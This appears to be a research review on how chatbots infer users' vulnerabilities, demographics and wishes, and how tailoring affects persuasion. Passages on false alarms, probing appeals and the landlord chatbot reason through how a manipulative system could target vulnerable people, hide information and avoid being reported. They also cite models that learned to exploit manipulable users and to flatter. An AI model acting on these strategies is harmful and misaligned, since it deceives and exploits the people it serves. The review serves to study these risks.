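Sometimes the assumption in a question comes from another person. In one *Cancer-Myth* question, a husband asks about surrogacy after his wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending her pregnancy so that she can have cancer treatment. The question assumes this advice is right, but the judgement is the doctor's. Patients often repeat what they have been told, so their questions may reveal more about their doctors' beliefs than their own.

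What a question reveals also depends on who is asking and for whom. Srikanth and colleagues give the example "Should I push grandparents for flu shot and tdap?" (Tdap is a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough.) On its own, the question could be about whether the vaccines are safe for elderly people. A reader who knew that a new mother had posted it on a parenting forum would guess that she is worried about her baby catching something from the grandparents. A system given only the sentence might infer that she doubts the vaccines, when she probably wants the grandparents to have them.

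Follow-up questions can help distinguish between these readings. A debater is likely to also ask for the other side's arguments, and a worried opponent of nuclear power may ask how far their house is from a reactor. But a teacher who prepares both sides of a debate every week would look undecided on every subject, even if they had strong opinions.

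## Can questions reveal when a person is vulnerable?

A vulnerability is a condition that makes a person easier to harm or mislead. It can be a gap in knowledge, as when someone who believes that antibiotics cure flu is easily sold antibiotics that won't help. It can also be illness, loneliness, grief or fear. People mention some vulnerabilities in their questions because they can't get a useful answer otherwise. Others leave only faint traces in the text, and a system that looks for them will wrongly flag many people.

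### Lasting conditions, passing states and particular appeals

Some vulnerabilities last for years, such as chronic illness, loneliness or a poor understanding of money, while others are temporary, such as panic, a deadline or the first months of grief. A long history of questions gives a system many chances to notice a lasting condition, but a passing state may show in only one conversation. Suicide research shows how different it is to detect lasting and passing risk. *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* (Comtois, Smythe and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers are getting better at identifying who is at increased risk, but do no better than chance at predicting when that risk is greatest.

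Vulnerable people are susceptible to some appeals but not others. Someone with an incurable illness may be tempted by a miracle cure yet easily recognize a fake job offer. A healthy, prosperous person who never doubts officials may lose their savings to a caller posing as a tax official.

In an invented example, a widow asks "my husband died in march, how do i close his bank account". She mentions her bereavement because the bank's procedure depends on it. People often mention illnesses, debts and deadlines for the same reason. They usually don't mention that they understand money poorly, but a system could infer it from a question such as "if i pay the minimum on my card every month will it be gone by christmas". Loneliness is harder to infer, because people who ask about spending a holiday alone may be looking forward to it. Few people know which dishonest appeal would work on them, so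 hardly anyone states it.

Some people also reveal that they have no professional to ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations with about 639,000 users, roughly 6% of whom wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of the conversations seeking advice and personal finance for 11%. Some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. An honest system could take extra care with its answer, but a dishonest one would have learned that no expert was likely to check it.

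### How many chatbot users disclose distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counted conversations instead of people, using Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of vulnerability, from none to severe. "Severe" meant extreme vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to someone's safety.

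| Sign | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% of Claude conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

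ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The yearly total could be much higher, because many of these states are temporary. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, but almost 8% if different people did so each week.

All the figures depend on how well the detectors work. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot, because the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 would add about 0.1 percentage points to an estimate, which is two-thirds of the figure for suicidal planning. Sharma and colleagues checked their ratings against human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be more than one level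 out only on the severe ones.

Anthropic uses a small model to scan Claude conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and shows a banner with sources of help when it finds them. The scan also picks up fiction about suicide, and Anthropic tries to detect when someone is asking how to help another person in distress. A novelist, a worried friend and a person in danger may therefore all see the same banner. Showing all three a helpline number does little harm, but a system that recorded them all as suicidal would be wrong about the novelist and the friend.

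### Depression and suicide risk

In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients with their medical records to see whether a program could tell which patients had been diagnosed with depression. Using posts from before the diagnosis, the program achieved an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media* reproduces a message in which one of the researchers' project accounts called this a "(rough) screening technology". When the program read only posts from the six months before the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.72, the figure cited in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*.

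Loneliness is harder to detect than depression. *Head versus heart* used Facebook posts to predict both, and its predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.20 for loneliness and 0.31 for depression. Age and gender alone gave correlations of 0.13 and 0.25, so the posts were unnecessary for much of what the program could predict about depression. By the formula used for personality traits, a correlation of 0.20 places people in the correct half, upper or lower, 56% of the time.

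The eRisk competition, which began in 2017, tests how early programs can detect such problems. In its first task, programs processed Reddit users' posts in date order and had to flag depressed users as early as possible. The penalty was 1 point for missing a depressed person and about 0.13 for a false alarm. A correct alarm received almost no penalty if it came early, but nearly the same penalty as a miss if it came late. A program could therefore score better by flagging people early, even if this produced some false alarms.

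Recent eRisk tasks are closer to a conversation with a chatbot. In 2025, the organisers had systems question language models that played people with different levels of depression. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a later entry in which several language-model agents use a structured procedure to screen for depression through conversation. Success with simulated people may not carry over to real ones, who can be evasive or may not recognise their own symptoms.

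Zero-shot neuroticism scores are little help in detecting vulnerability. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found a correlation of only 0.025 between GPT-4o's neuroticism scores for 102 people and those people's own scores.

For suicide risk, searches may be more revealing than posts, because people tend to hide stigmatised problems from an audience. In a pilot study by Comtois's team, 26 people who had attempted suicide shared their Google histories. Some had searched increasingly often and then stopped the day before an attempt, while others had searched most just before it. A system that checked only for an increase in searching would therefore have misinterpreted the stop in the first group.

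The team then tried to follow 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts for a year, but only 485 of the 15,120 records in its survey system led to an eligible participant. Many people dropped out, and others couldn't download their search data or had too little of it. The paper describes recruitment and does not report how well searches predict attempts. Comtois and colleagues add that technology companies already use their own data to predict suicide risk, but don't publish the details or accuracy of their methods.

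The companies mostly publish information about how their models respond. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation. ChatGPT now keeps short notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. In difficult tests that ran across several conversations, this and related training improved its rate of safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 39%. The figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT recognises that someone is at risk, since it could respond safely without doing so.

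Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports on tests by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Testers posed as distressed teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents when a child may be in serious danger, but it sent no alert even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The tests don't show whether ChatGPT failed to detect the danger or detected it but rated it below the threshold for contacting a parent.

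### Signs of illness in search histories

People often search for symptoms before they see a doctor. *Inferring individual attributes from search engine queries and auxiliary information* (Soldaini and Yom-Tov, 2017) used a few labelled examples and population statistics to identify searchers who might have certain cancers. Other early studies reported high accuracy for lung and pancreatic cancer, with an AUC of 0.89 for lung cancer. But these studies lacked medical records and counted people as having cancer if their later searches suggested it, so some of the "patients" may have been healthy.

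Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, compared women's Google search histories with their confirmed diagnoses. Doctors had referred the 235 women to a London hospital with suspected gynaecological cancer, and 61 turned out to have cancer. A program counted the words and word pairs in each woman's health-related searches and learned which ones distinguished the women with cancer from the others. Its AUC was 0.64 using searches that ended a year before the referral and 0.74 using searches that ended 60 days before.

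The paper's headline figure is an AUC of 0.82, for the 153 women who had searched for a medical condition. This is partly an estimate, because the researchers adjusted the score upwards to compensate for the smaller group. It was also the best result from many time windows. Adding the women's answers to a symptom questionnaire lowered the AUC to 0.77, although more information should help. With so few patients, the program may not have reliably separated useful clues from coincidences.

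The usefulness of such a program depends on how common cancer is among the women it screens. At one setting, it found 36% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 8% of the other women. In this group, where 26% had cancer, about 61% of the women it flagged would have the disease. If a search company applied the program to a population in which one woman in 1,000 has an undiagnosed gynaecological cancer, and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in 220 of the women it flagged would have cancer.

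Posts and searches can also reveal other illnesses. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, the Facebook posts of 999 patients improved on predictions from demographic facts for 18 of 21 groups of diseases, including diabetes and psychosis. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* reviews a study in which a program used searches to distinguish 42 young people with schizophrenia or related disorders from 74 healthy volunteers, with an AUC of 0.74. The patients made fewer and shorter searches, so a person's searches might reveal illness even if none of them mention a symptom. However, research on individuals' searches and mental health remains scarce, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*.

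### How ChatGPT guesses who is under 18

OpenAI already tries to infer one kind of vulnerability, youth, on a very large scale. In January 2026, it began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 so that it could restrict sensitive content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, including how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and their stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics people discuss. Most of these signals are not in the text of a question.

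ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. It had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Sherwood News. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the version for teenagers. Common Sense Media points out that it is unknown how well the system detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

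The 12% figure doesn't show how many of the flagged accounts belong to adults. Suppose that one account in ten belongs to a minor and that the system wrongly flags 5% of adults (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults, so about a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. OpenAI accepts some of these errors and chooses the safer version when it is unsure. Adults who are wrongly flagged can correct the mistake, but they give up some privacy by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company.

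### Can text predict who will give in?

Predicting who will believe a lie or follow bad advice is a different task from detecting distress, but the study of Claude conversations offers some indirect evidence about it. Sharma and colleagues also rated how far each conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The more vulnerable a person seemed, the more often the conversation had this potential, and the more often the person showed signs of actual harm, such as regretting a message Claude had written for them.

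Actual harm was more strongly linked to treating Claude as an authority or being emotionally attached to it than to being in distress. Remarks such as "you know better than me" may therefore reveal more about susceptibility than a description of a crisis does, and they need little interpretation. But the same Claude model used the same transcript to rate both the person's condition and the harm. A dramatic conversation could have received high ratings on both, which would make the links look stronger than they are.

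Chenhao Tan and colleagues tested this more directly in *Winning Arguments* (2016), using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They tried to predict from the original post alone whether its writer would later report a change of mind, and their programs did only slightly better than chance. People who wrote "I" more often were somewhat more likely to change their minds, and people who wrote "we" were less likely to. Current models might find more clues, but people on this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may differ from people who ask a chatbot for help.

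Neither study involved fraud. A direct test would be to score people's susceptibility from their questions, send a harmless imitation scam to a random sample of them, and check whether the scores predicted who fell for it. Without such a test, detecting grief or debt in someone's questions gives a reason they might be easy to deceive, but doesn't show whether they are. A system may not need to predict this in advance, since models trained on user feedback have learned to single out users on whom manipulation works.

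### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that 2% of a system's users are vulnerable in some particular way. A detector has a sensitivity (another word for recall) of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly passes over 90% of the people who aren't vulnerable. Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 16 | 4 |
| Not vulnerable | 98 | 882 |

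Only 16 of the 114 people the system flags, or 14%, are vulnerable. Whether this high error rate protects the people who use the system depends on the consequences of a mistake.

A clinician pays for false alarms. Each one takes up appointments, frightens a healthy person and may lead to unnecessary treatment. If finding a vulnerable person brings a benefit b and a false alarm costs c, acting on the flags is worthwhile only when:

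16 × b > 98 × c

The benefit must therefore be more than about six times the cost, which it may not be for a clinic that has to give each flagged person a long assessment.

For a manipulator, c may be close to zero, because a failed appeal might take only a few words and most people would ignore it. The manipulator would then do better to try it on all 114 people, even though 98 attempts would be wasted. If c were exactly zero, the manipulator could try all 1,000 people and wouldn't need a detector.

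A detector is most useful to a manipulator when attempts carry some risk. Suppose an oracle tries to exploit people's fears, and each person who isn't vulnerable has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. If it approached everyone, at least one of the 980 people who aren't vulnerable would almost certainly report it. If it approached only the people the detector flagged, it would reach 16 of the 20 vulnerable people and 98 others, and the chance that none of those 98 would report it is about 37%.

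The system could also improve its guesses before taking the risk. If it applied an equally accurate second test to the 114 people, using independent evidence from a later conversation, about 13 vulnerable people and 10 others would remain, raising the share who are vulnerable from 14% to 57%. In practice, the second test would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes, because a novelist who asked about suicide in one conversation may well ask about it again in the next.

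Some appeals can reveal whether a person is vulnerable. The system might tell the widow that she could come back and talk whenever she felt alone. Someone with plenty of company would ignore the offer. If she accepted it, her reply would show that she was lonely, and the system would have more chances to influence her. Her friends, reading the offer, would probably think it was kind.

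## Do current models form a picture of the user without being told to?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told a model to guess something about a writer, and many models did so even from a neutral question. When a tenant simply asks about a deposit, the reply contains no guess about their age or income, but the model might still answer differently if they sounded young or poor. Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a model changes its answer because of what it infers about the user, without being told to. They look for it in the numbers a model computes as it reads and in the answers different users receive.

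### Reading a model's internal numbers

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from those numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

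The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and σ is a function that converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using texts whose answers they know, then test the probe on new texts.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model. Because they had no real conversations labelled with facts about the users, they used 13,900 conversations written by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, each meant to reflect an invented user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. For one set of probes, they added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at that point. For a second set, they left out the added sentence and read the activations at the end of the user's last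 message.

Both sets were right more than 90% of the time, which looked like strong evidence that the model keeps a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether such accuracy requires a language model by training a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters.

| Attribute | Probe with added sentence | Probe without it | Word and letter counts |
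|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The counts did about as well as the probes because the text of the conversations made the answers obvious. A model told to make a user's gender show will put clues to it in the user's messages. Some of the clues also came from the writing habits of the model that generated the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

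The reanalysis shows that the probes' accuracy isn't evidence of a user model, because activations that merely preserved the wording would produce the same scores. Llama-2 may still have one, since a system that did represent the user's age would also score 98% on these conversations. Garg notes that telling the two apart would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### Pushing the numbers

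A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether it matters, researchers change the activations while the model is writing, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

The direction comes from the probe's weights, and N sets the strength of the push. Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat as it answered 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question by pushing the model towards opposite groups, for example low and high status, and asked GPT-4 which answer fitted which group. With the better set of probes, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, while the model pushed towards low status stated that there were no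 direct flights.

Garg's reanalysis didn't test steering, so these results still stand. They show that the model's answers depend on something along these directions, but not that an ordinary user's words would move the activations as far as the researchers did. It is also unclear what the directions represent. If the invented poor users often talked about saving money, the direction could represent "cheap travel" rather than "this user is poor", and either could make the model leave out the direct flights.

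### Cues that do not state the answer

A stronger reply to Garg's criticism is to train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another with hardly any of the same wording. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. The messages also described other people, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to distinguish the user's attributes from those of others.

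The researchers then applied the probes to users who gave only a name or an occupation. For Magistral, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names almost perfectly (AUC 0.989). For the three larger models, the gender readings correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87). This suggests that the probes detect more than the wording of statements like "I'm a woman", which would be of little help in classifying a user who says only that they are a nurse.

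This answers much of the criticism about wording, but there is another possible explanation. "Nurse" and "woman" often occur together in the text that models learn from, and much older programs that represent single words as lists of numbers contain the same association with no user involved. The probe may detect only that a conversation mentions something associated with women, not that the model has drawn a conclusion about the person typing.

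Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, also trained probes on users' introductions, with a "no information" category for introductions that gave none. Their simulated users then asked about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group. When the items were associated with Asian people, the share of conversations in which the probe indicated that the model represented the user as Asian rose from 7.4% to 98.8% for Google's Gemma 2 and from zero to 24.6% for Llama 3.1. One fault in the probes was that their age readings for both models drifted towards "child" in conversations with no stereotyped items.

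Some users stated which group they belonged to and then mentioned interests associated with another. When white users did this, Gemma's probe more often predicted the group associated with their interests than the group they had stated. Gender stereotypes affected all three models tested.

Users would be unlikely to discover a model's picture of them by asking. When a simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation that included Asian-associated items, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

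Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer the models back towards an identity the user had stated. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect requests like the festival story mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### Identity or topic?

A model could recommend K-pop because it represents the user as Korean or because the user has been talking about Korean food. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to identifying the mechanism but could not settle which explanation is right. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at a race, gender or age, and ended each with a request for five films. The hints significantly changed the recommendations in four to seven of nine conditions, depending on the model. Hints that the user was Black or a child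 did so in all five models, and hints that the user was white did so in none.

For each pair, the team measured how far the hints had moved the activations in the layers that mattered most. Bigger movements went with bigger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. They then tried to suppress the effect by shrinking the part of the activations that pointed in the hint's direction:

new part = (1 − α) × old part

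Setting α to 1 removes that part. In one test on the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, an α of 5 cut the share of films associated with the hinted race by 13 percentage points, while interfering in a random direction changed almost nothing. An α of 5 reverses the part and makes it four times its original size, so the researchers were pushing the model the other way, which goes further than switching the effect off. Still, this usually worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made Mistral's recommendations more stereotyped.

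Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American festival, may get films about Black families only because the films fit the topic.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with men, it chose the male-stereotyped job from a pair 83% of the time, compared with 63% for a sport associated with women. (A caption in the paper suggests that the 63% may be the share of female-stereotyped jobs, which would make the difference larger.) The same doubt applies to this result, because a love of boxing might suggest a physical job without GPT-5 inferring the user's gender. GPT-5's activations are not public, so this evidence comes only from its answers.

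Real conversations contain fewer convenient hints. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) examines about 34,500 conversations between chatbots and people who had reported facts about themselves. The researchers added an unrelated question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor, and compared three open models' answers across groups of users. Even between the groups that differed most, the significant differences in recommended salary averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by as much as $20,000.

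Conversation topic was the best predictor of the answers. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Young people talk about job searches more often, so they can receive slightly lower recommendations without the model inferring anyone's age. People who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, for no obvious reason. Even when two people from the same group had discussed the same broad topic, Gemma 3's salary recommendations to them differed by $1,494 on average, and by only $14 more if they belonged to different groups.

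The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven facts about users from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Llama 3.3 was considerably better at inferring country in the earlier study of ChatGPT logs, but it had people's complete histories.

If models formed one stable picture of, say, a Black user, different signs that a user is Black should change their answers in similar ways. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and measured how each changed the advice from three models, including GPT-5.2. The changes had an average correlation of 0.66 between different kinds of sign for the same racial group, but 0.98 between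 Black and white users when the kind of sign was the same. The 0.98 may partly reflect format, since any note placed before a question can affect the answer. Even so, the results fit separate reactions to names, dialects and subjects better than a single profile.

### Guessing what the user wants to hear

A model can also respond to what a person seems to want from the conversation, and this may affect the answer more than the person's age or race does. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers prompted models to describe the person behind a message, and called the descriptions verbalised assumptions. When the messages asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation".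 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in more than a quarter of their descriptions of people on a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. For ordinary WildChat prompts, most of the common phrases concerned creative writing.

The models wrote these descriptions on request, so the descriptions can't show that the models assume the same thing when nobody asks. To connect them with ordinary replies, the team had models score each message on nine scales, such as how much the user wanted emotional support. They trained probes to predict the scores from Llama's activations, then steered Llama along the resulting directions as it wrote advice. Steering towards "wants emotional support" produced more validation, and steering towards "wants information" produced less. Steering had little effect on factual errors, including false assumptions about cancer.

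The experiment shows that these directions affect how much Llama reassures people. It is weaker evidence that Llama holds an assumption about each user, because many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may have learned to recognise emotional wording that any model could detect.

The researchers suggest that models reassure too much because they learned from conversations between people. For messages worded to invite reassurance, 94% of participants' answers named emotional support or encouragement as what the writer would want from another person. When participants imagined sending the same messages to an AI, 58% of answers did. The two groups received differently worded questions, which may account for some of the gap. Even at 58%, a model that assumed these users wanted support would be right more often than not. This doesn't show that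 support is good for them, especially in the Reddit posts, where the researchers had chosen people whom other users judged to be in the wrong.

### When the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots now save notes about their users and draw on those notes in later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. They entered the opinions as custom instructions or led ChatGPT to save them as memories, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

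When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders to the "Republican" with custom instructions, and universal education and renewable energy to the "Democrat". Neither had mentioned immigration or energy, so ChatGPT had added opinions that often accompany the stated ones. Its answers about recent science news and the effects of climate change were much the same for both. The researchers asked most questions only once per version, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Custom instructions also openly invite ChatGPT to personalise its answers, so the saved memories are a better test, and they produced similar but milder differences.

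Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from posts on the same Reddit forum. In each case, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the researchers counted the replies that did not hint at fault. They compared replies written with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short profile based on those conversations.

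| Model | No history: replies finding no fault | Change with full conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Knowledge of the student can't explain the whole increase. Conversations of the same length that contained nothing about any student also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The profiles held less information than the full conversations but usually had a larger effect, probably because they came with an instruction to personalise. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, shows that the increase is avoidable.

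Political explanations gave clearer evidence that a model's answers depend on what it can infer about the user. Students rated how closely explanations by Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Giving the model a student's chat history made no significant difference on its own, but when the model could describe the student's politics accurately, its explanations moved towards the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. From two weeks of mostly practical questions, GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45%.

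### Service, stereotyping and influence

Some adaptation serves the user. A child who asks for films should get different suggestions than an adult would, and Yan and colleagues point out that suppressing the signal for age could remove this protection along with the stereotypes. But the studies rarely measured whether people were better off. Jain and colleagues asked students whether an explanation matched their politics, which doesn't measure whether it helped them understand the policy.

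Stereotyping is easier to demonstrate, because researchers can plant a misleading cue and test whether the model relies on it. Gemma gave a user's hobbies more weight than their stated gender, both in its activations and in some of its answers. The evidence is strongest in conversations built to contain stereotypes. The differences between groups were small in real conversations, at least when the model had only one conversation to use.

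Sycophancy is harder to classify. A person who asks for reassurance about a quarrel may get it and still be left with a false belief about the quarrel. Sycophancy can therefore influence people even if the system has no goal of influencing them.

Adaptation aimed at influence means using inferences about a reader to get them to believe or do something that serves another goal. The models in the previous section that learned from user feedback to single out people on whom manipulation worked come closest. Their training rewarded approval, and information about the user helped them get it. Probes for age and ratings of flattery would not detect such a goal because they measure how an answer changes, not what the change achieves for the system. Researchers could test for it by giving a model something to gain from its reader, such as a sale, and checking whether it then used the same cues differently.

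## How much more persuasive is an answer fitted to its reader?

Tailoring means using what one knows or guesses about a reader to write a message that influences them. In experiments, language models change people's minds, but tailoring their messages has usually added little. Those experiments mostly tested simple kinds of tailoring, though, and the average gain can be small even when the effect on a few people is large. Advertisers and political campaigns have paid for tailoring for decades, and many people fear that language models will make it cheap and powerful.

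### What a system could do with the knowledge

Suppose a company working for landlords runs the chatbot that the tenant asks about the deposit, and has instructed it to get tenants to settle for half. The chatbot could use information about the tenant to choose an argument. A tenant who is short of money may care most about getting half the deposit this week, while one who hates conflict may care more about ending the quarrel. The chatbot could also match its tone to the tenant's personality, for example by being brisk with one person and chatty with another.

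A system might be better at persuading a tenant to settle if it answers the tenant's real objection. If the tenant fears that settling would look like admitting to damage, one sentence on that point may persuade them more than a page on the cost of going to court. Timing could help too, because the tenant may be more willing to settle just after an angry phone call than a week later. But a system that only answers questions would have to wait for the tenant to ask at the right moment.

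The chatbot could also leave out information that the tenant wouldn't notice was missing. Some countries have free services that settle deposit disputes. If the tenant's questions suggest they have never heard of one, the chatbot can leave the service out without stating anything false. A tenant who knew about the service would notice the omission and might stop trusting the answer.

Most experiments have tested only the choice of argument and tone. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of what to leave out. People received preferences to act on, such as liking safety but not speed in AI development, and saw only part of the information about several proposals. A persuader then tried to change their choice of proposal, so it helped to know what each person valued and had not yet seen. As the title suggests, the models could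 persuade people without planning around that knowledge.

### Experiments that found an advantage

In the best-known early experiment, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook ads to more than 3.5 million people. They used people's page likes to find groups likely to score high or low on extraversion or openness, then showed each group ads written for high or low scorers on that trait. Ads that fitted the group led to up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't. However, Facebook's software selected who within each group saw which ad, so the people who saw matched and mismatched ads may have differed in other ways. As *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes, the researchers did not claim they could successfully target every individual.

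In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write persuasive messages and tested them in seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In most of the studies, people judged messages written for different personalities or values, such as one iPhone ad for extraverts and another for introverts. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

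Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers had personality scores for the 297 participants from surveys six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad based on the trait on which they differed most from average. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points more persuasive, on a seven-point scale, than those who first saw a generic one. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, though nobody had to pay. Neither difference was significant for Nike trainers.

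In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found small effects when political ads matched readers' openness. They started with real Facebook ads, then had language models rewrite them for people high or low in openness. People rated ads as more persuasive when the match was closer, but the effect was less than half as strong for ChatGPT's versions as for the original ads.

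The researchers estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They count people who rate the ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, which is a much weaker test than whether people change their vote. They also cite a review by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022), which pooled 702 tests of matched messages from before ChatGPT and found a small average benefit (r = 0.17).

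Warning people doesn't seem to remove the advantage of tailoring. The tailored iPhone ads did about as well when Matz's team told people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from three studies of pop-up warnings on political ads.

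The most widely quoted result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, each arguing a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them. Human opponents who received the facts did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

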